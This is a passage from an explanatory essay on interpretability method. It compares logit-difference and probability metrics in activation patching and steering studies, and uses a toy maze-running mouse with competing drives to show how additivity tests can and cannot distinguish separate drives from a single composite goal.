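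Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found two such attention heads in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". When Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt by swapping a name, the probability of the correct name fell to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so it was missed. With a stronger alteration, the probability was 0.0005 and the metric missed both heads. The logit difference detected both heads in both cases.

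Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together and compared the peak effect with the sum of the layers' separate effects. With probability as the metric and noise as the alteration, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The softmax alone could produce such an excess when the right answer starts out unlikely, but they report that the excess was typically at least 20% across their metrics and methods, so the layers probably also interact at the logits.

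In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend the logit difference over probability. They give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. Baselines of 0.16% and 13.5%, respectively, would produce these increases.

Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference because a language model's final activations are a sum of contributions from its components. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it can't easily add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the size of that change depends on all the other components. They acknowledge that normalisation complicates this and that a component's output may depend on what other components do.

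One example is a backup head, an attention head that becomes active when another one fails. Suppose the main head adds 2 to the logit difference, and the backup adds 1.4 if an experimenter removes the main head. Removing the main head then lowers the difference by only 0.6, removing the inactive backup changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction contrast is −1.4. This is a real interaction at the logits, which a logit analysis should detect.

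The logit difference can also mislead, because a patched-in activation that simply damages the model can push all the answers towards equal odds. If the wrong answer was ahead, the difference then moves towards the right answer, and the damage looks like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately and calculating several metrics. Where the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. Researchers may reasonably use accuracy, though, to confirm that they have found the whole mechanism behind a skill, because they want to explain whether the model gets the answer right.

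Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, report both logits and probabilities in a study of multiple-choice questions. They give three reasons for keeping probabilities:

- They show how the answer letters compare with every other token, which affects what the model writes.
- They are comparable between models whose logits have different scales.
- They separate a change in the answer letters from a general change across the whole vocabulary.

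The first reason matters even when the logit difference between two answers is large. If the logit for "A" is 2 higher than the logit for "B", the model is about seven times as likely to write "A" as "B". But if other tokens have 99% of the probability, it will write "A" less than once in a hundred replies.

Recent steering studies use both logit and probability scales. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tests Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-answer questions and measures the effect of steering on each question as the change in the logit difference between the answer that matches the target behaviour and the one that doesn't. Bigelow and colleagues (2026) model steering as a shift in log-odds, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues (2026) plot the probabilities of individual tokens and concepts.

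In these studies, a shift of 2 in the logit difference counts equally towards the average whether the model was undecided or almost certain, so a steering vector can have a large average effect but change few answers. However, Braun recounts one of the main findings, by Tan and colleagues, that steering vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. This is a crossover interaction between the vector and the input, so no increasing rescaling of the logit difference could remove it.

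### Drives that take turns

The argument for logits assumes that both drives act on every decision, but each drive could instead control some decisions alone. Suppose the cheese drive controls half of the mouse's visits and the corner drive controls the rest. Enlarging the cheese then affects only the visits that the cheese drive controls, and weakening the corner drive affects only the others.

| Condition | Cheese rate when the cheese drive is in control | Cheese rate when the corner drive is in control | Overall cheese rate |
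|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Larger cheese alone | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Weaker corner drive alone | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The overall rate is the average of the two columns, so the effects add exactly in probability. The corresponding log-odds are −2.20, −0.85, −0.85 and 0, and their contrast is −0.50. A researcher who always used logits would report that the interventions weaken each other, even though neither changes anything that the other affects. If the drives had acted together and the interventions had been independent at the logits, applying both would have sent the mouse to the cheese 62% of the time.

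This is another case of the pooling problem, but here the pooled situations are internal states of the mouse. An experimenter who knew which drive was in control on each visit could analyse the two groups of visits separately and would find no interaction in either.

The four overall rates alone can't show that the drives take turns, because drives that act together and partly weaken each other could produce the same rates. The baseline also matters. Rates of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 are additive in both probability and log-odds, so an experiment with those results can't distinguish between the two accounts.

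Changing the temperature can help show whether the drives act together or take turns. Suppose temperature affects the choice each drive makes but not which drive is in control. With the larger cheese alone, the mouse takes the cheese 30% of the time at T = 1. If the drives act together, lowering T to 0.25 reduces this to 3%, and greedy choice reduces it to zero. If they take turns, the rate rises to 35% at T = 0.25 and to 50% under greedy choice, because the mouse then always takes the cheese when the cheese drive is in control.

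Repeated choices can also help show whether one drive is in control or the drives act together. Suppose the mouse meets two identical forks on the same visit, and the same drive stays in control at both. With the larger cheese alone, it turns towards the cheese both times on 15% of visits. If the drives acted together and the choices were independent, it would do so on only 9%. Other hidden differences between visits could produce a similar pattern, so the experimenter has to keep the maze and the earlier steps the same.

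Access to the network allows a more direct test of whether its drives take turns. A network with no memory or internal randomness computes the same logits whenever it receives the same input, so its drives can't take turns on that input. Drives can take turns only when something varies, such as the maze, a memory of earlier steps, or the text a language model has sampled so far. A language model that sometimes writes an argument for the cheese and sometimes for the corner before it answers may behave like the mouse in the table. An experimenter can look for this by checking whether the logits fall into two groups as the memory or the text varies.

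### One goal with two parts

Even if an experiment gives a contrast of zero in the logits and the evidence rules out drives that take turns, the mouse may not have two competing drives. It could have a single goal that values each outcome by adding a term for cheese and a term for being in the corner. Simonsohn's house buyer, whose price is the sum of two values, is an agent of this kind.

Let the value of an action be

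V(action) = w1 × cheese reached + w2 × corner reached,

and let the softmax use these values as logits. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 4, the branch to the cheese has a logit of 1 and the branch to the corner has a logit of 4, exactly as in the first example. An intervention that raises w1 by 2 adds 2 to the cheese logit, and one that lowers w2 by 2 subtracts 2 from the corner logit. The resulting probabilities are the same as for a mouse with two separate drives.

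In the table below, each mouse goes to the cheese 10% of the time with neither intervention and 30% of the time with either one alone.

| Structure | Cheese rate with both | Contrast in log-odds | Contrast in probability | Cheese rate with the larger cheese alone at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drives that act together | 62% | 0 | +0.12 | 3% |
| Two drives that take turns | 50% | −0.50 | 0 | 35% |
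| One goal with two added terms | 62% | 0 | +0.12 | 3% |

More data of the same kind would not show whether the agent has two drives that act together or a single goal. The equation above works just as well if w1 and w2 are the strengths of two drives. A third path that passes the cheese and ends in the corner would have a logit of 5 on either account, because both drives favour it and both terms of the goal add to its value. As long as the two accounts assign the same logits in every situation, they predict the same choices at every temperature.

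Even an interaction in the logits wouldn't show whether the mouse has one goal or several. Suppose its only goal is to get food, but it values only the first 3 units. The cheese branch starts empty, and two interventions each put 2 units of food at its end. Either one adds 2 to the branch's value, but both together add only 3, so the contrast in the logits is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Two drives that partly suppress each other could give the same result.

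### Evidence beyond additivity

To tell two drives from one composite goal, an experimenter has to find out where the influences combine and what else their sum controls. *Path patching* can help find where they combine. It changes the signal from one component to another while leaving the first component's other connections alone. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can distinguish a component that affects the output directly from one that works through an intermediate component, whereas ordinary patching may not.

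In the mouse, the experimenter would look for activations that carry a combined value for each branch. If holding these activations fixed removes the effects of both interventions, both influences pass through them. If the cheese intervention still has an effect, at least part of its influence bypasses them. Finding that both influences pass through activations very close to the output would be weak evidence of a combined value, because every influence on the choice passes through the logits anyway.

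It is therefore important to test whether the combined value also governs other decisions. Suppose each intervention shifts the log-odds by 2 at the fork. The experimenter then gives the mouse two levers, one opening a way to the cheese and the other a way to the corner. If a single goal drives both decisions, the two interventions should again have equal effects. Both effects might be 1 instead of 2 if lever choices are noisier, but their ratio should stay the same. Effects of 2 and 0.5 at the levers would count against a single goal, because the mouse would be trading cheese against the corner at different rates in the two decisions.

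A constant ratio is weaker evidence, since two separate drives could happen to keep the same relative strength in both tasks. It becomes more convincing if the ratio holds across many different tasks and if changing the suspected value signal shifts choices in all of them as predicted. Removing one influence while leaving the other intact doesn't settle the question, because this is possible whether the influences are terms in a single sum or separate drives.
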